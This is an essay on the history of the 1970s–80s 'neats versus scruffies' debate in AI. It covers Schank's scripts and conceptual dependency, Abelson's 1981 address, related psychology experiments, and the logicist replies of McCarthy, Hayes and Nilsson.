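# Roger Schank and the "neats versus scruffies" divide in artificial intelligence

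## Where the words "neat" and "scruffy" came from and whom they described

"Neats" and "scruffies" are informal names for two groups of artificial intelligence researchers who disagreed, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, about what a thinking machine should consist of. Neats wanted to base AI on a small set of general, formal principles, usually mathematical logic. Scruffies expected intelligence to require many specific mechanisms and a great deal of detailed knowledge, and they judged ideas by building programs and seeing what they could do. Most accounts credit Roger Schank of Yale University with coining both terms, and he became the standard example of a scruffy.

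Schank trained in linguistics, worked on AI at Stanford and moved to Yale in the summer of 1974 to study human memory with the social psychologist Robert Abelson. In *Cognition, Computers, and Car Bombs*, Lehnert recalled that she arrived as a student that summer and within a few months was writing code for a program that read stories and answered simple questions about them. The group's main tools were scripts, which are stored outlines of familiar events such as a restaurant meal, and conceptual dependency, Schank's scheme for representing the meaning of a sentence in terms of a few primitive actions.

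### Knowledge representation and predicate logic

Much of the quarrel concerned knowledge representation, or how a program stores information about the world. An early puzzle for Lehnert at Yale was the sentence "John gave Mary a book". A reader knows that Mary now has the book, and that giving a book is a different kind of event from giving a kiss. A program can't use either fact unless somebody has found a way to encode it and a procedure for using it.

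Predicate logic is the standard formal language for stating facts about objects and relations and deriving conclusions from them. A programmer might write ∀x (Canary(x) → Bird(x)), which means "for every x, if x is a canary, then x is a bird", and then ∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x)). Given the fact Canary(Tweety), the program can derive Bird(Tweety) and from that Flies(Tweety). Logic is attractive because its rules of inference work the same way whatever the symbols stand for, and guarantee a true conclusion if the starting sentences are true. But ostriches are birds that can't fly, so the second sentence is false, and everyday knowledge consists largely of generalizations like it that have exceptions.

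In *Knowledge Representation in Scruffy Worlds*, the science-studies scholar Poirier (2018) contrasts logic with frames, which Marvin Minsky of MIT proposed in 1974. A frame is an outline of a typical situation with slots for the details. Someone who enters a room and sees a sofa and a television might apply the living-room frame, then switch to the waiting-room frame after noticing bulletin boards, magazines and a receptionist's desk. They have made a good guess from experience and then replaced it, without proving anything. Minsky thought real thinking starts from defective knowledge and repairs it slowly, if at all, and he called the logicians' preoccupation with consistency "incredibly destructive" to work on models of mind.

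### Abelson's 1981 address

The earliest known use of the two words in print is in Abelson's *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science* (1981), the text of a keynote address to the Cognitive Science Society. Abelson described an identity crisis in cognitive science, then a new field shared by psychologists, linguists and AI researchers. Some of its members wanted above all to describe thought as it is, including its messiness, while others put exactness first and would give up realism for it. He compared the two groups, respectively, to the left-wing and right-wing personalities described by the psychologist Silvan Tomkins. Left-wing personalities find value and truth in individuals and their reactions, and right-wing personalities find them in rules that hold however anyone reacts.

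He credited a similar distinction to "an unnamed but easily guessable colleague of mine", who believed that the major clashes in human affairs are between neats and scruffies. Neats care most about order and want to know what is coming. Scruffies look for "the rough-and-tumble of life".

This definition does not mention logic or computers. Abelson found the same division in art, politics, religion and child rearing, and said he was exaggerating only slightly when he traced the main disagreements in cognitive science to it. He hoped the two outlooks could be fused, but he argued against starting neat, because people who do so take small, timid steps and consider only problems that their formal tools can handle. He gave the example of anthropologists who, some 25 years earlier, had found that a few components, such as sex and generation, precisely described the kinship terms of different societies.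 They hoped to analyse culture and language in general the same way, but very little outside kinship terms and pronouns turned out to be so orderly.

Abelson preferred to start scruffy and then tidy up, and he admitted that Yale had tidying to do. He called the Yale viewpoint "quintessentially scruffy" but insisted that scripts obeyed tight constraints. Events had to cause or enable one another, and nobody could step off an airplane directly into a swimming pool. His group had left most of these constraints unstated, so SAM, the Yale story-reading program, would have accepted a restaurant script in which the customer ate the check and handed the food to the cashier. It bothered him that the neats seemed to have taken over the idea of constraint when scruffy programs depended on it so heavily.

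### Who coined the words, and when

*EP 4.4* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2008), an instalment of a history of early AI and digital fiction, identifies the colleague as Schank. Schank had already claimed the distinction himself in *The Current State Of AI*, a 1983 opinion article for *AI Magazine*. There he mentioned a dispute between "formalists" and "more intuitive researchers" which he had "elsewhere" called the neat/scruffy distinction, though he did not say where. He added that it was "not all that important really" and "more or less an internal dispute in AI". The remark falls under the fourth of seven issues facing the field, and the article puts far more weight on learning. Abelson's address two years earlier had presented the distinction as a theory of human conflict, but Schank's article described only a disagreement among colleagues.

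The date is less certain. Later accounts tend to put the coinage in the early or middle 1970s; Poirier, citing Daniel Crevier's history of AI, gives the early 1970s. That date is hard to reconcile with Lehnert's recollection of a 1975 meeting at MIT, where she gave her first conference talk and which the whole Yale group attended. She wrote that the Yale students had begun to understand that their methods put them left of centre, but that nobody had yet coined the term "scruffy". She credited Schank and Abelson jointly with both terms and dated their spread through AI to the years just after the 1981 address.

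In January 1996, Engelson, Hirst and colleagues compared recollections of the words' origin on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, in *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?* (1996). The first guess was a planning paper from 1987. Someone then cited a 1986 conference paper and thought people must have been using the words in speech since at least the 1970s. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, had always seen Abelson credited and thought the date was "more like 1980". Three other contributors, including Minsky, pointed to the 1981 address. Nobody named an earlier document, and no printed use from before 1981 has been found since.

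Abelson credited someone else with the words, and Schank accepted the credit. That is better evidence than McDermott's recollection, though his attribution to Abelson is understandable because Abelson's name is on the paper. Lehnert was writing long after the event, but she attended the 1975 meeting and tied her memory to it, so her account deserves more weight than an undocumented date in a later history. Schank most probably began using the words in conversation at Yale between that meeting and 1981, and McDermott's guess falls within that period.

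### The split before it had a name

Abelson had described a very similar division years earlier. In *The Reasoner and the Inferencer Don't Talk Much to Each Other*, his paper at the same MIT meeting, he observed that AI researchers used "reasoning" and "inference" for two quite different traditions. Reasoning meant applying logical or mathematical rules to abstract propositions to reach abstract conclusions. "Inferencing" meant using informal common sense to go from concrete facts to concrete conclusions, and Abelson placed frames and scripts in this second tradition.

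At this stage he was describing kinds of mental process more than kinds of people, and he thought both could probably exist within a single intelligent system. He was interested in how badly they communicated. In experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, subjects read a short biography of a man whose hobbies included carpentry and mathematical puzzles, then judged whether he was more likely to be an engineer or a lawyer. Some were first told that 70 per cent of the group he came from were lawyers. Their judgements were no different from those of subjects who were given no figure, or who were told that 70 per cent were engineers. Yet subjects who saw only the percentages used them correctly. It was as though the mental process that interpreted the biography had no access to the one that understood the statistics.

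Abelson then imagined a shopper who cannot find a cart. The shopper's inferencer asks the reasoner for help. The reasoner works out from general principles that any flat object with a large surface will do, and recommends dragging the groceries along the floor on an overcoat. The inferencer objects that the coat will get filthy, and the reasoner replies that this is not its department. Abelson wanted AI systems in which the two cooperated better. He admitted that he did not know how to build them, and suggested this as a major problem for the next decade. In his address six years later, he described people who would not accept each other's work as a legitimate part of the science.

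### Three meanings of the labels

Researchers came to use "neat" and "scruffy" in at least three senses, and switching between them causes much confusion. In 1981, Abelson used the words to describe temperament, either a liking for order or a tolerance of mess.

In a narrower sense, the words described two approaches to representing knowledge. In Poirier's account, neats wrote knowledge in formal logic and wanted it to be complete and consistent, while scruffies believed the world was too messy for that and built working systems with frames, special procedures and whatever else worked. This distinction resembles another argument of the 1970s, between "declarativists", who stored knowledge as statements separate from the procedures that used it, and "proceduralists", who built much of the knowledge into the procedures.

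The words also described a way of doing research. Lehnert discussed the labels alongside her own distinction between problem-driven researchers, who start with a problem and look for a technology that can handle it, and technology-driven researchers, who start with a technology and look for a problem that suits it. She remembered Schank as firmly problem-driven, however big and messy the problem. A problem-driven researcher could still choose logic if it seemed best for the problem, so this sense of the words does not determine which representation a researcher would use.

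The senses of the two words are easily confused, as in the Jargon File, a slang glossary. Its entry *neats vs. scruffies* correctly describes the dispute as mixing two issues, the place of logic and the relation of AI to human thought. But it then associates neats with systems that reason the way people say they reason, and scruffies with not caring about the resemblance as long as the program works. That description of scruffies fits Schank badly, since his 1983 article described the scientific purpose of AI as finding out how people think, and his closest collaborator was a psychologist.

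### Who belonged where

Commentators agree that John McCarthy of Stanford, who named artificial intelligence, was the model neat, and that Nils Nilsson of the nearby research institute SRI, who argued for logic in a 1983 address, was also a neat. They usually name Schank and Minsky as the scruffies and often add Edward Feigenbaum, whose expert systems relied on large stores of specialist knowledge. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman, writing in the thread with Engelson and colleagues, recalled that laboratories consciously differed through most of the 1970s. He said Stanford favoured logic, theorem provers and general-purpose methods, while people at MIT held that clean general methods could not work without a lot of domain-specific knowledge.

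Where researchers worked did not reliably indicate which camp they belonged to, though. Sloman himself noted that Schank had come from Stanford and that David Marr, at MIT, tried to make the study of vision neat. Feigenbaum was also at Stanford.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon are even harder to place. Their General Problem Solver looks neat because it was meant to be general, but they designed it to simulate human decision-making, an aim much closer to Yale's than to McCarthy's. When Sloman sorted researchers by their aims, he put Newell and Simon's followers in a separate group of people who wanted to model and explain the internal processes of human thought.

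Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author and by reputation an archetypal neat, spent part of the 1970s on a plan to formalise what everyone knows about the physical world, a very untidy subject for a logician. Hayes told Poirier in 2016 that Schank had once called him a "neat with a scruffy heart", which he took as a great compliment. He thought the declarative-procedural controversy rested on a false dichotomy, because logic is a set of ideas for justifying inferences, not a style of programming. In his view, logic could therefore give frames a clear meaning instead of competing with them. Others combined the approaches in working systems. Eugene Charniak's 1981 representation language, FRAIL, used both predicate logic and frames. The designers of KL-ONE, another system of the period, drew on frames to describe concepts and on logic to assert facts about them.

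In *Neat Versus Scruffy*, an article in the *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing*, Poirier (2025) observes that histories of the field often sort researchers into such pairs, and she treats the pairs as classifications that the researchers themselves made. This seems right, and it is a reason to use the labels carefully. Her dissertation traces other divisions that cut across the one between neats and scruffies. Researchers had to choose, for instance, between deep knowledge of a narrow field and shallow knowledge of everything, and between a language rich enough to express complicated facts and one in which a program was guaranteed to reach an answer in a finite number of steps. The choice of language divided people who agreed entirely about the value of formal precision.

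A 1985 survey in *AI Magazine* is consistent with this. Rogers Hall and Dennis Kibler attributed much of the field's apparent confusion to differences in researchers' underlying methods and aims. They needed more than two categories to describe those differences, and asked authors to state their perspective when reporting results.

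## Schank's case for purpose-built knowledge structures

Schank came to AI through an interest in machine translation. People can translate between two languages without seeming to think in either, so he supposed that the mind stores meanings in a form independent of any language, and he wanted programs to use that form too. In *Language and Memory*, Schank (1980) recalled that his first version looked much like English words joined by arrows. It therefore had the same ambiguities as English. "Have" means different things in "have a soda", "have ten dollars" and "have cancer", and numbering the senses did not help, because the senses of many words partly overlap.

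### Conceptual dependency

Schank found a solution while working on the sentence "I want money". Someone who wants money wants another person to do something that transfers the money to them. Schank could fill in the object, the giver and the receiver, but he had no name for the action, so he called it "trans". Giving, taking, buying and selling all turned out to involve the same action. His scheme, conceptual dependency, eventually had about a dozen such primitive acts. ATRANS, the later name for "trans", is a transfer of possession. PTRANS is a change of place, MTRANS is the passing on of information, and INGEST is eating or drinking.

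"John gave Mary a book" and "Mary received a book from John" have different verbs and different grammatical subjects, but they share one representation:

ATRANS (actor: John; object: book; from: John; to: Mary)

A programmer can now write one rule for both sentences, that the receiver has the object after an ATRANS. "Mary took a book from John" changes only the actor. A sale involves two transfers, with the book going one way and the money the other. Giving someone a kiss involves no ATRANS, which explains the contrast that had puzzled Lehnert.

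The scheme also showed where a program had to supply something the speaker had left out. For example, someone offers a friend chocolate and the friend replies, "I just had an ice cream cone." To recognize this as a refusal, a program must infer several things the friend didn't say: that receiving the chocolate would let the friend eat it, that eating it would produce a feeling of satisfaction, and that the ice cream has already produced that feeling.

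Schank complained that predicate logic neither represented meaning adequately nor gave each meaning one standard form. One programmer may write Gave(John, Mary, Book1) and another Received(Mary, Book1, John), and the rules of inference will not connect the two until somebody adds a sentence linking them. The complaint is fair, but it concerns vocabulary, since a logicist can adopt a single predicate for transfers and keep the logic. Schank defended his list of acts mainly as useful, because his students were writing programs that had to communicate with one another. He cared less about whether the list was ultimately correct.

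### The restaurant script

Conceptual dependency let the Yale group link the sentences of a text into causal chains, in which an act results in a state and the state enables another act. This failed on stories about restaurants. Writers leave out the connections between entering, ordering and paying because readers already know them, and nobody can work out step by step that a man will order and pay from the fact alone that he has entered a restaurant. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, Schank and Abelson (1975) introduced the script, in effect a stored causal chain, to supply these connections, along with SAM, the program that applied it.

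The restaurant script has roles (customer, waitress, cook, cashier), props (tables, menu, food, bill, money) and conditions for starting, namely that the customer is hungry and has money. It also has scenes. Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, a paper for the 1975 MIT meeting, wrote these out in primitive acts from the customer's point of view. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, illustrated the idea with a three-sentence story in which John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves. The story fits Schank's scenes like this:

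| Scene | Acts in the script | What the story states |
|---|---|---|
| Entering | Go in, find a table, go to it, sit down | John went to a restaurant |
| Ordering | Receive the menu, read it, decide, tell the waitress | He ordered lasagna |
| Eating | Receive the food, eat it | Nothing |
| Exiting | Ask for the check, tip the waitress, pay the cashier, go out | He paid and left |

SAM, short for Script Applier Mechanism, would first translate each sentence into conceptual dependency. The word "restaurant" can call up the script, but only when the context involves getting fed; a sentence about delivering fuel oil to a restaurant should not. SAM then compares the sentence with patterns in the script. The pattern for entering requires only that a person move inside a restaurant, so it matches whether John walked in or came in from the subway. John then fills the role of customer. The second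 sentence matches the act of ordering and makes lasagna the food. The third matches paying and leaving. These come after the eating scene, so SAM fills in the acts between ordering and paying, with John as the customer and lasagna as the food, and infers that John ate the lasagna.

The story doesn't guarantee this conclusion, and the script had other paths. In one test story, John went to a restaurant, sat down, got mad and left. SAM's retelling added that no waiter had come to the table, and it did not include a meal. In another, John ordered a lobster, got it quickly and left a large tip. SAM summarized the story by saying that he went to a restaurant and ate a lobster. When asked about the size of the tip, it answered that John probably remembered the quick service.

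These were impressive answers for the mid-1970s, but the program had full scripts only for restaurants, buses and subways. The restaurant script alone ran to about 64,000 characters.

### Why content should decide form

Scripts don't help with unfamiliar situations. In one of Schank's examples, a man wants to become chief supervisor at his plant and decides to get some arsenic. Nobody has a script for this, but readers understand it, and they would understand it just as well if the man wanted to be king. Schank proposed that readers use plans, which are general methods for reaching a particular kind of goal. Someone who wants an object that another person controls can ask for it, explain why they need it, bargain, threaten or steal. The choice depends partly on whether the owner values the object and who is more powerful.

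A script records a fixed order of events, while a plan records alternatives and the conditions for choosing among them. In *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding* (1977), Schank and Abelson concluded that when the content of knowledge changes drastically, its form should change too. The Natural Language Understanding Wiki quotes their promise to generalize where possible but not to "force generality where it seems unnatural".

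This was a practical argument as well as a matter of taste. A few facts about John and a restaurant imply an endless number of true but useless conclusions, and logic alone does not indicate which ones a reader needs. Schank held that knowledge of the situation has to guide inference. A logicist could write every event in the restaurant script as a sentence of logic, but would still need a way to apply those sentences together when John walks in. Schank made a similar point about search in his 1983 article, where he argued that a program with a huge store of information needed representations that made clever search algorithms unnecessary. His example was an automated travel agent that has complete information about resort hotels. Before it can search, it has to establish what to look for on a particular customer's behalf, which he thought was much harder than the search itself.

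Schank still allowed for general principles. He expected a very small number of goals and methods to cover the plans people use, and he described these goals and methods as a new set of primitives on top of the primitive acts.

### Abelson's reasons for starting scruffy

In his 1981 address Abelson added a historical argument. The formal analysis of kinship terms, which had failed to extend to most other vocabulary, was only the first of his examples. He also discussed rational decision theory. Its models assign a probability and a utility, or degree of value, to each possible outcome of a choice. In the usual version, the value of an option is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability,

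EU = Σ pᵢuᵢ,

and the model predicts that people will choose the option with the highest total. Abelson wrote that human subjects overwhelmingly disobeyed such predictions. Some researchers had tried to rescue the theory by training their subjects to obey it, which he could not believe revealed anything about human psychology.

His next example was mathematical models of learning, which were rich as mathematics but turned out to apply to very few problems. He then criticized the formal study of language as a route to understanding thought, and compared it to explaining baseball through the physics of an idealized bat striking an idealized ball. A physicist might learn a lot about where the ball could go, but would never discover what an inning or a double play is, because people invented those rules on top of the physics. He argued that people have likewise invented systems of rules for using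 language that nobody could infer from its forms alone.

Researchers who start from the problem can at least use it to decide what is important. Abelson conceded that they may not know how to approach it, and that others may call their methods sloppy and ad hoc.

These examples all concern the description of human beings. They are good evidence that a formalism can succeed in one area of human life and fail in the rest, but they don't show that a machine could not reason well by logic. That conclusion also requires the premise that an intelligent machine has to work as people do. Schank accepted this premise. He saw no alternative to modelling people, and he thought machines would have to equal people before they could improve on them. A logicist who wanted a competent machine, humanlike or not, could agree with Abelson about kinship, gambling and baseball and still try to build the machine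 with logic.

### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the conversation program ELIZA, had already made the accusation Abelson anticipated. In a passage quoted by Wardrip-Fruin, he complained that Schank had given no evidence that conceptual dependency was anything better than a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, "that happen to work on specific classes of examples". If the same group writes both the rules and the test stories, success on those stories is weak evidence that the rules will work on others.

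Wardrip-Fruin supports the objection with Abelson's earlier "ideology machine". Abelson had presented it as a general model of political belief, into which a user could load any ideology as data. His demonstration version used the Cold War views of a Goldwater conservative. But the program's procedures, as well as its data, divided the world into good and bad actors and searched for ways to explain away any good deed by the bad ones, so changing the data could not have made it model a liberal. By 1973 Abelson acknowledged that it modelled the "true believer" and not ideological thinking in general. The program contained more of his assumptions than he first realized, which is a risk for any system with so much hand-written knowledge.

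In 1981 Abelson answered the charge of being ad hoc, without mentioning Weizenbaum. He argued that the definition of a script already rules out most sequences of events. Each event has to cause or enable another, and because the sequence is a stereotype, it can't depend on accidents. The transactions, the people taking part, the physical settings and the props must each change coherently within the sequence. He and Schank had concentrated on scripts, plans, goals and themes (the sources of people's goals) because these structures come up often and sharply limit what can happen next.

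The reply is convincing about scripts as a theory but much less so about SAM. Abelson admitted that SAM would have accepted the script in which the customer ate the check. The script would fail only by not matching any realistic story, which he called a very weak way of recognizing absurdity. He said that a later Yale program, POLITICS, was less vulnerable. In SAM, though, the constraints were largely known to the people who wrote the scripts rather than built into the program, which was close to what Weizenbaum had suspected.

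### Testing scripts on people

If scripts are part of human memory, psychologists should be able to measure their effects without using Yale's programs. Bower and colleagues looked for these effects in a series of experiments, mostly with Stanford students.

They began by asking 161 students to list about 20 things people usually do in one of five situations, such as visiting a doctor or eating in a restaurant. They had earlier asked for completely ordinary, boring stories, but students wrote interesting stories about boring lectures. The lists overlapped heavily. The 33 students who described a restaurant meal mentioned 730 actions, of which only four were mentioned by just one person. In a second experiment, 30 students divided ten stories into their natural parts and largely agreed on where the divisions fell, as expected if scripts consist of scenes.

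The next two experiments tested memory. Students read 18 short stories based on nine scripts. Some scripts appeared in one story and others in two or three. For example, a student might read about John visiting a doctor, Bill visiting a dentist and Harry visiting a chiropractor, with each story mentioning different steps of a visit to a health professional. After 20 minutes of other work, 18 students wrote down what they remembered. In a separate recognition test, after 30 minutes, 45 students rated each sentence from 1 (sure they had not read it) to 7 (sure they had).

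| Stories read from the same script | Share of recalled actions that were in the script but not in the story | Rating of stated actions | Rating of unstated script actions | Rating of other false sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 5.46 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 31% | 5.40 | 4.62 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 28% | 5.59 | 4.81 | 1.86 |

Students remembered things from the script that the stories had never stated. They rejected most of the other false sentences, so they weren't simply guessing that anything plausible had happened. A test of order gave a similar result. Twelve students studied lists of script actions in which a few were out of place. They later put 50 per cent of the correctly placed actions in the exact position where they had seen them, but only 18 per cent of the misplaced ones. On average, they moved the misplaced actions about halfway back to their usual positions.

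The evidence on reading speed was weaker. Students read a sentence in 2.60 seconds when the sentence before it described the previous step in the script, and in 2.73 seconds when it described the step two back. But at three steps back they took 2.68 seconds, so reading time did not increase steadily with distance.

The experiments are good evidence that people have something like scripts, but they did not test whether people store them in Schank's primitive acts. They also raised a difficulty for the original theory. Reading about Bill's visit to the dentist made students more likely to misremember the story about John's visit to the doctor. Bower and colleagues pointed out that this should not happen if a reader fills in a separate, complete copy of the script for each story, because the copies could not affect one another. They preferred a model in which readers store the stated events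 of each story separately, but all the stories activate the same general script. As memory of the exact sentences fades, people rely on that activation and cannot tell which story it came from.

### From scripts to shared memory structures

Schank was not surprised that people confused doctors with dentists, since most people have done so, but his theory could not explain it. He and Abelson had thought of scripts as rooted in particular kinds of experience, with one for dentists and another for doctors. He could have added a script for visits to health professionals in general, but that would not explain why somebody might confuse a dentist's waiting room with an accountant's. That would require a still more abstract script for all office visits. He concluded that people have no complete dentist script in memory.

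He proposed replacing it with memory organization packets, or MOPs, each of which holds what many kinds of experience have in common. A visit to the doctor draws on at least five. Waiting rooms belong to a MOP for visits to professionals' offices, and paying the bill belongs to one for contracts. The doctor script keeps only what is peculiar to doctors. People assemble these pieces as they need them and store what happens in the same pieces afterwards. This would explain the confusions. If a patient reads a magazine with holes in all the pictures and the dentist then pokes him in the eye with a drill, he will probably remember the poke as something that happened at the dentist's. He will store the magazine with his other memories of waiting rooms, and he may forget which office it was in.

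Unusual events can also help people make predictions. Schank described Legal Seafood, a Boston restaurant where customers paid before they ate. Someone who knows it and later has to pay first somewhere else will be reminded of Legal Seafood, and can use that one memory to predict what will happen next. Schank thought this kind of reminding was central to understanding.

The new theory went further than the data. The experiments had shown confusions among different health professionals, but the accountant example was Schank's own conjecture, and he supported MOPs mostly with examples from everyday life. MOPs also made programs harder to write, since a program could no longer just apply a script and had to consult several levels of memory at once. Still, Schank had changed his theory because of a result that neither he nor his students had chosen, which is a partial answer to Weizenbaum. The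 change also moved the theory from scruffy towards neat, as Abelson recommended, because a fact about waiting rooms was now stored once and used for every kind of visit.

### Learning and cases

By 1983 Schank was openly dissatisfied with Yale's own programs. A story-understanding program could read the same story three times in a row without getting bored or even noticing, which he thought destroyed its credibility as an intelligent system. He declared that a program that does not learn "is no AI program at all", and admitted that this definition would disqualify most people in the field. When a program's prediction failed, he wanted it to explain the failure, correct the rule responsible and recognize the situation the next time. He also wanted it to build up its knowledge gradually, without a programmer having to supply everything at the start.

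Schank made a related proposal about expert systems, which at the time usually stored a specialist's knowledge as rules. He agreed that experts can state rules, but he believed that in the hardest problems they rely on particular cases that are unusual and memorable. He therefore proposed systems that consisted mainly of such cases and whose main task would be to find the most relevant one. He suggested an automated judge as a good first attempt, because the law already works this way. The idea, which became known as case-based reasoning, extends his account of reminding from restaurants to professional skill.

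A program that collected its own cases and formed its own generalizations would also be much less open to Weizenbaum's objection, because no programmer would have fitted its knowledge to the examples in advance. But in 1983, by Schank's account, almost none of the programs written at Yale changed as a result of experience.

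## The logicists' case and their exchanges with the scruffies

By 1983 Schank wanted programs that gained knowledge without a programmer rewriting them. John McCarthy had wanted this since 1958, when he proposed the advice taker, a program that would store what it knew as sentences in a formal language and deduce from them what to do. McCarthy, though, expected people to supply the knowledge by telling the program things. He said a program had common sense if it automatically deduced a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it already knew and anything people told it.

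### McCarthy's reasons for using logic

In *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1987) gave several reasons for writing knowledge as logical sentences. A sentence can be true in far more situations than program code can be useful. The person supplying a fact does not have to understand how the program works or what it will do with the fact. McCarthy called the existing ways of teaching programs "education by brain surgery". One fact can also serve many purposes, because a program can combine it with others and deduce the consequences. SAM, for example, contained the fact that restaurant customers pay, but used it only to understand stories. A program that stored the same fact as a sentence could also use it to plan a meal out, including how much money to bring.

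He admitted that nobody had yet built such a system. Programs that relied on general deduction often produced many useless conclusions before they reached the one they needed, and their axioms were true only within a narrow domain. Many practical programs stored sentences but used ad hoc procedures to draw conclusions from them, usually because this was faster. A database of general facts that any program could use was "still a goal".

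Schank had made the same complaint about useless conclusions, and it was one of his reasons for using scripts. McCarthy thought the need for specialized inference would be temporary. He expected researchers to find better ways of controlling general inference, for instance by also writing the advice about what to try first as sentences. He had little to support this forecast except the lack of an alternative he thought better. In a short draft from the same year, *Yet another try at Daedalus article* (1987), he wrote that the task had proved difficult "but there seems to be no good alternative".

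### Tweety and nonmonotonic reasoning

Exceptions were a more basic problem, which better control of inference would not solve. Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion, because the original proof still holds.

Suppose a program has concluded Flies(Tweety) from Bird(Tweety) and ∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x)), and someone then adds that Tweety is an ostrich and that ostriches do not fly. The program can still prove Flies(Tweety), but it can now also prove the negation, ¬Flies(Tweety). In ordinary logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the program can also prove any other sentence, including ones that have nothing to do with birds.

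A programmer could try to list the exceptions:

∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ostrich(x) ∧ ¬Penguin(x) → Flies(x))

But nobody can complete the list of exceptions, which would also have to cover birds with broken wings and birds in small boxes. The program would then have to prove that Tweety was none of these before concluding that Tweety flies. People, by contrast, assume that a bird flies until they learn otherwise.

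Nonmonotonic reasoning, which researchers began to formalize in the late 1970s, allows a program to make such assumptions and withdraw them. McCarthy's version, circumscription, can handle Tweety with a predicate Ab, for "abnormal":

∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Flies(x))

A model of a set of sentences is a possible state of affairs in which they are all true. If the program's only fact about Tweety is that it is a bird, Tweety is abnormal in some models and normal in others, so ordinary logic yields no conclusion about whether Tweety flies. Circumscription considers only the models in which the set of abnormal things is as small as the facts allow. In those models nothing is abnormal, and Tweety flies. Adding the fact that Tweety is an ostrich makes Tweety abnormal in every model, so the program withdraws its conclusion without contradiction.

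The method also covers obstacles that nobody has thought of in advance. McCarthy's example was crossing a river by boat. A program can assume that the boat is usable, then drop that assumption if told that the boat leaks or that a fence runs down the middle of the river.

McDermott devised a harder test, the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man called Fred. The program should conclude that Fred dies. It is given the rules that guns normally stay loaded and that living people normally stay alive. In the intended model, the shot kills Fred. But in another model the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait, and Fred survives. The second model replaces Fred's death with a different abnormal event, and the early methods of minimizing abnormality did not rule out either model, so a program using them could not conclude that Fred dies. Vladimir Lifschitz,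 a colleague of McCarthy's, found axioms that gave the right answer, although McCarthy expected them to need further changes.

Nonmonotonic reasoning addressed part of Minsky's complaint that logicians cared too much about consistency. It also lacks one of logic's main attractions, the guarantee that true premises lead to true conclusions. McCarthy acknowledged that such reasoning was "conjectural rather than rigorous" and that nobody had yet worked out in general what a program should minimize.

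### Hayes on frames and scripts

Patrick Hayes argued that frames were not a rival to logic at all. Nebel, in *Frame-Based Systems*, quotes his claim that most of what frames contain is "just a new syntax for parts of first order logic", where first-order logic is another name for predicate logic. The same argument applies to scripts. Part of the restaurant script, for example, could become

∀e (RestaurantVisit(e) ∧ ¬Ab(e) → ∃c ∃f (Customer(c, e) ∧ Food(f, e) ∧ Orders(c, f) ∧ Eats(c, f)))

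This means that in every normal restaurant visit, a customer orders some food and eats it. The script's roles and props have become relations, and Ab allows for the customer who gets mad and leaves. Given the right further sentences about John, a program could infer from this that he ate his lasagna, as SAM did.

The translation is useful because it gives the script a precise meaning. Until then, a frame or script meant only whatever the program did with it. But the translation doesn't explain why the script should mention ordering and eating but not the color of the cashier's shoes, or when the program should use the sentence, which was the problem Schank designed scripts to solve. Nebel accepts that, if Hayes is right, frames cannot express anything new, but points out that they may still have other advantages.

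The logicists did not claim that logic would solve the problem of choosing facts. In a passage quoted by Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, Nilsson conceded that their approach offered "no special insights into what conceptualizations to use". Hayes was working on that problem in his plan to formalize everyday physical knowledge, but logicists could disagree about what a program should know. McCarthy (1986), in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, thought Hayes's plan was "on the wrong track" because its way of describing events in space and time made most everyday reasoning needlessly cumbersome.

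### Nilsson's propositional doctrine

Nilsson made a stronger claim than McCarthy by using logic to define the field. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (1982) held that AI was mainly about languages for representing knowledge and techniques for manipulating what they express. He compared it to applied mathematics, whose methods are useful in many subjects outside mathematics. He concluded that AI researchers should usually care more about the form of a representation than about its content. He made an exception for common sense, partly because it belonged to no other discipline. He also argued for excluding low-level vision and muscle control from AI because they seemed to depend on quite different technology.

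Nilsson (1983) developed this view in *Artificial Intelligence Prepares for 2001*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He described an AI built on "a declarative representation of knowledge", in which programmers could tie individual terms to special code or stored data suited to the problem. He called the underlying view the propositional doctrine, which holds that a program should represent most of its knowledge in a logic-like language and use it by inference.

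Nilsson's answer to the scruffies was to attach procedures to logical terms. He agreed that AI programs use ad hoc structures, but he thought AI researchers mostly took them from the subjects their programs dealt with rather than inventing them. A travel program, for instance, might need the distance between two towns. Its programmer can attach the term Distance(x, y) to a procedure that finds the towns on a stored map and measures the distance, instead of writing an axiom for every pair of towns. The rest of the program can then reason about distances in logic.

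Nilsson also argued that many programs that did not look like logic were in effect theorem provers. One of his examples was MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing bacterial infections. Its rules had the form "if these findings hold, then there is evidence for this organism". To test whether an organism was present, MYCIN looked for rules with that conclusion and tried to establish their conditions, if necessary with more rules. Similarly, to prove Q, a theorem prover can find a sentence P → Q and try to prove P. The comparison describes MYCIN's search well, but it omits the numbers that MYCIN attached to its conclusions to show how strongly the evidence supported them. MYCIN's rules for combining these numbers were not rules of logic.

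Nilsson called the controversy between neats and scruffies a "nonissue". This makes sense if attachment works as he hoped, because scruffies can then build the special structures while neats write the sentences that connect them. Schank might have liked another proposal in the address, that the field build a "computer individual" that would exist continuously over time. Such a system would be very different from a program that could read the same story three times without detecting the repetition.

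### The teaching panel and Bundy's reply to Schank

The two sides had already argued in public about what to teach. At IJCAI-81, the 1981 international AI conference, Nilsson and other neats on an education panel said that students needed a strong grounding in theory, including predicate logic. The scruffies, led by Schank and Feigenbaum, replied that courses in these subjects were unnecessary and even harmful. Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh, who had thought the argument was settled years before, described it in *What Is the Well-Dressed AI Educator Wearing Now?* (*AI Magazine*, vol. 3, no. 1, 1982). Nilsson's comparison of AI with applied mathematics appeared in the same issue.

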